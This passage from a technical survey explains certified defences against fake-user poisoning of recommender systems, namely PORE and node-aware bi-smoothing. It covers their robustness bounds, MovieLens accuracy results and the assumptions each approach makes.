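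The method is (e, r)-robust for a user if at least r items from a chosen set stay in the user's list, whatever ratings e fake users give. The set can be the user's original recommendations or, as in the experiments, the hidden items that the user is known to like. Let p_r be the r-th highest share of base models that vote for an item in this set. Leaving aside a small rounding term, r items are safe if

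$$p_r > \min_{1 \le c \le N-r+1} \frac{P_c + \sigma}{c}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{s}{n+e}\,\binom{n+e}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s} - \frac{s}{n}$$

where n is the number of genuine users and σ limits the extra votes that the attack can create. To find P_c, take the N − r + 1 items outside the set with the most votes, and add up the vote shares of the c weakest.

For MovieLens-100k with samples of 200, σ is 0.057 for one fake user and 0.219 for three. Each user is in about 21 per cent of the samples, so no item's share can exceed 0.212. To push a user's last remaining relevant item out of a list of ten, fake users have to lift ten rivals above it. If three fake users could instead put all their extra votes behind one rival, no item would be safe. Dividing those votes among ten rivals lowers the threshold to at most 0.043, so an item is safe if about a fifth of the base models that include the user vote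 for it. With ten fake users, it would need about 96 per cent of those models' votes.

PORE cannot train a model on every possible sample, so it estimates the vote shares from 100,000 base models by default. Training time grows in proportion to the sample size, so on MovieLens-100k this takes roughly 21,000 times as much computation as training one model on all users. The models can be trained in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but using fewer makes the estimates less certain and so weakens the guarantee. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 models.

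Voting does little harm to accuracy when there are no fake users. On MovieLens-100k, Precision@10, the share of recommended items that are relevant, was 0.333 with PORE and 0.331 with a single item-based model trained on all users. On MovieLens-1M it was 0.263 with PORE and 0.270 without. With BPR as the base algorithm, PORE raised precision from 0.324 to 0.363 on MovieLens-1M. These comparisons used larger samples than the default for the guarantees, with 300 users instead of 200 on MovieLens-100k and 1,000 instead of 500 on MovieLens-1M. Larger samples weaken the guarantee as the number of fake users grows.

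### Deleting users and ratings at random

PORE allows each fake user to rate the whole catalogue, which few attackers would risk because such accounts are easy to spot. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, limit each fake user to τ ratings. Before training each base model, their method deletes all of a user's ratings with probability p_n, and each remaining rating with probability p_e. All traces of ρ fake users disappear with probability

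$$\hat p = \big(p_n + (1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}$$

With p_n = 0.9, p_e = 0.8 and τ = 10, this is 76 per cent for three fake users and 39 per cent for ten.

Lai and colleagues compared the method with PORE on MovieLens-100k, using an item-based recommender, τ = 10 and 100,000 random samples. The table shows their certified precision as the average number of relevant items in a list of ten. The first row gives the actual number without an attack, and the other rows give the guaranteed minimum.

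| Fake users | PORE | Node-aware bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Ten fake users are about 1 per cent of this dataset's users, which is the usual budget in poisoning experiments. At that budget, even the better method guarantees a relevant item to at most 18 per cent of users. The limit of ten ratings is also strict, since the average MovieLens-100k user has rated 106 films and attackers often give each fake user as many ratings as a real one. With τ = 106, deleting individual ratings would add almost nothing to the guarantee.

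An attack can fail even when the guarantee against it is low. In the same study's tests on the Cora-ML citation network, one version of the method kept 80.8 per cent accuracy under a real attack with 50 injected nodes, although it could not certify any predictions.

The guarantees also largely fail to cover promotion attacks. Even if nine of the ten items in every list are safe, an attacker may still put the target in tenth place for everyone, which gives a hit ratio of 100 per cent. Jia and colleagues leave for future work a limit on how many people an attack can show its target to.

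### What each approach assumes

| Approach | Assumption about the attack | What the platform needs | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR | Its effect resembles a shift of at most ε in each embedding | No labels | One, with about twice the computation |
| GraphRfi | Fake users carry correct labels or behave like known fraudsters | Reliable fraud labels | One |
| PDR | Undetected fake users behave differently from genuine ones | Some fraud labels, which may contain errors | One |
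| PORE | At most e fake users, with any number of ratings each | Clean data to calculate the guarantee | 100,000 by default |
| Node-aware bi-smoothing | At most ρ fake users, with at most τ ratings each | Clean data to calculate the guarantee | 100,000 in the recommender test |

The need for clean data is a practical problem because a platform cannot be sure that nobody has already poisoned its records. Neither study tested its guarantee on a graph-based recommender. Both methods' proofs apply to any base algorithm, including LightGCN, but training LightGCN 100,000 times would take a great deal of computation.

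Some defences already combine these approaches with regularisation. SIM detects suspicious items, then penalises their similarity to users. The message-clipping defence has a proven limit, but only for test-time edge attacks. In the PDR experiments, the recommenders also used ordinary weight decay. The PDR study describes fraud detection and robust training as complementary, but it only compares PDR with adversarial training and doesn't test them in combination.

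A platform could also use a regularised model as the base algorithm in PORE without changing the proof. Regularisation would strengthen the guarantee if it made models trained on different samples agree more often on relevant items, but would weaken it if it made the individual models less accurate.

Detection could support the guarantees too. A platform can enforce the assumed limit on ratings per fake user by training on at most τ ratings from any account. But with τ = 10, this would discard about 90 per cent of the average MovieLens-100k user's history, so a platform would do better to apply the limit only to new or suspicious accounts. The guarantee would then depend on the platform's ability to recognise those accounts.
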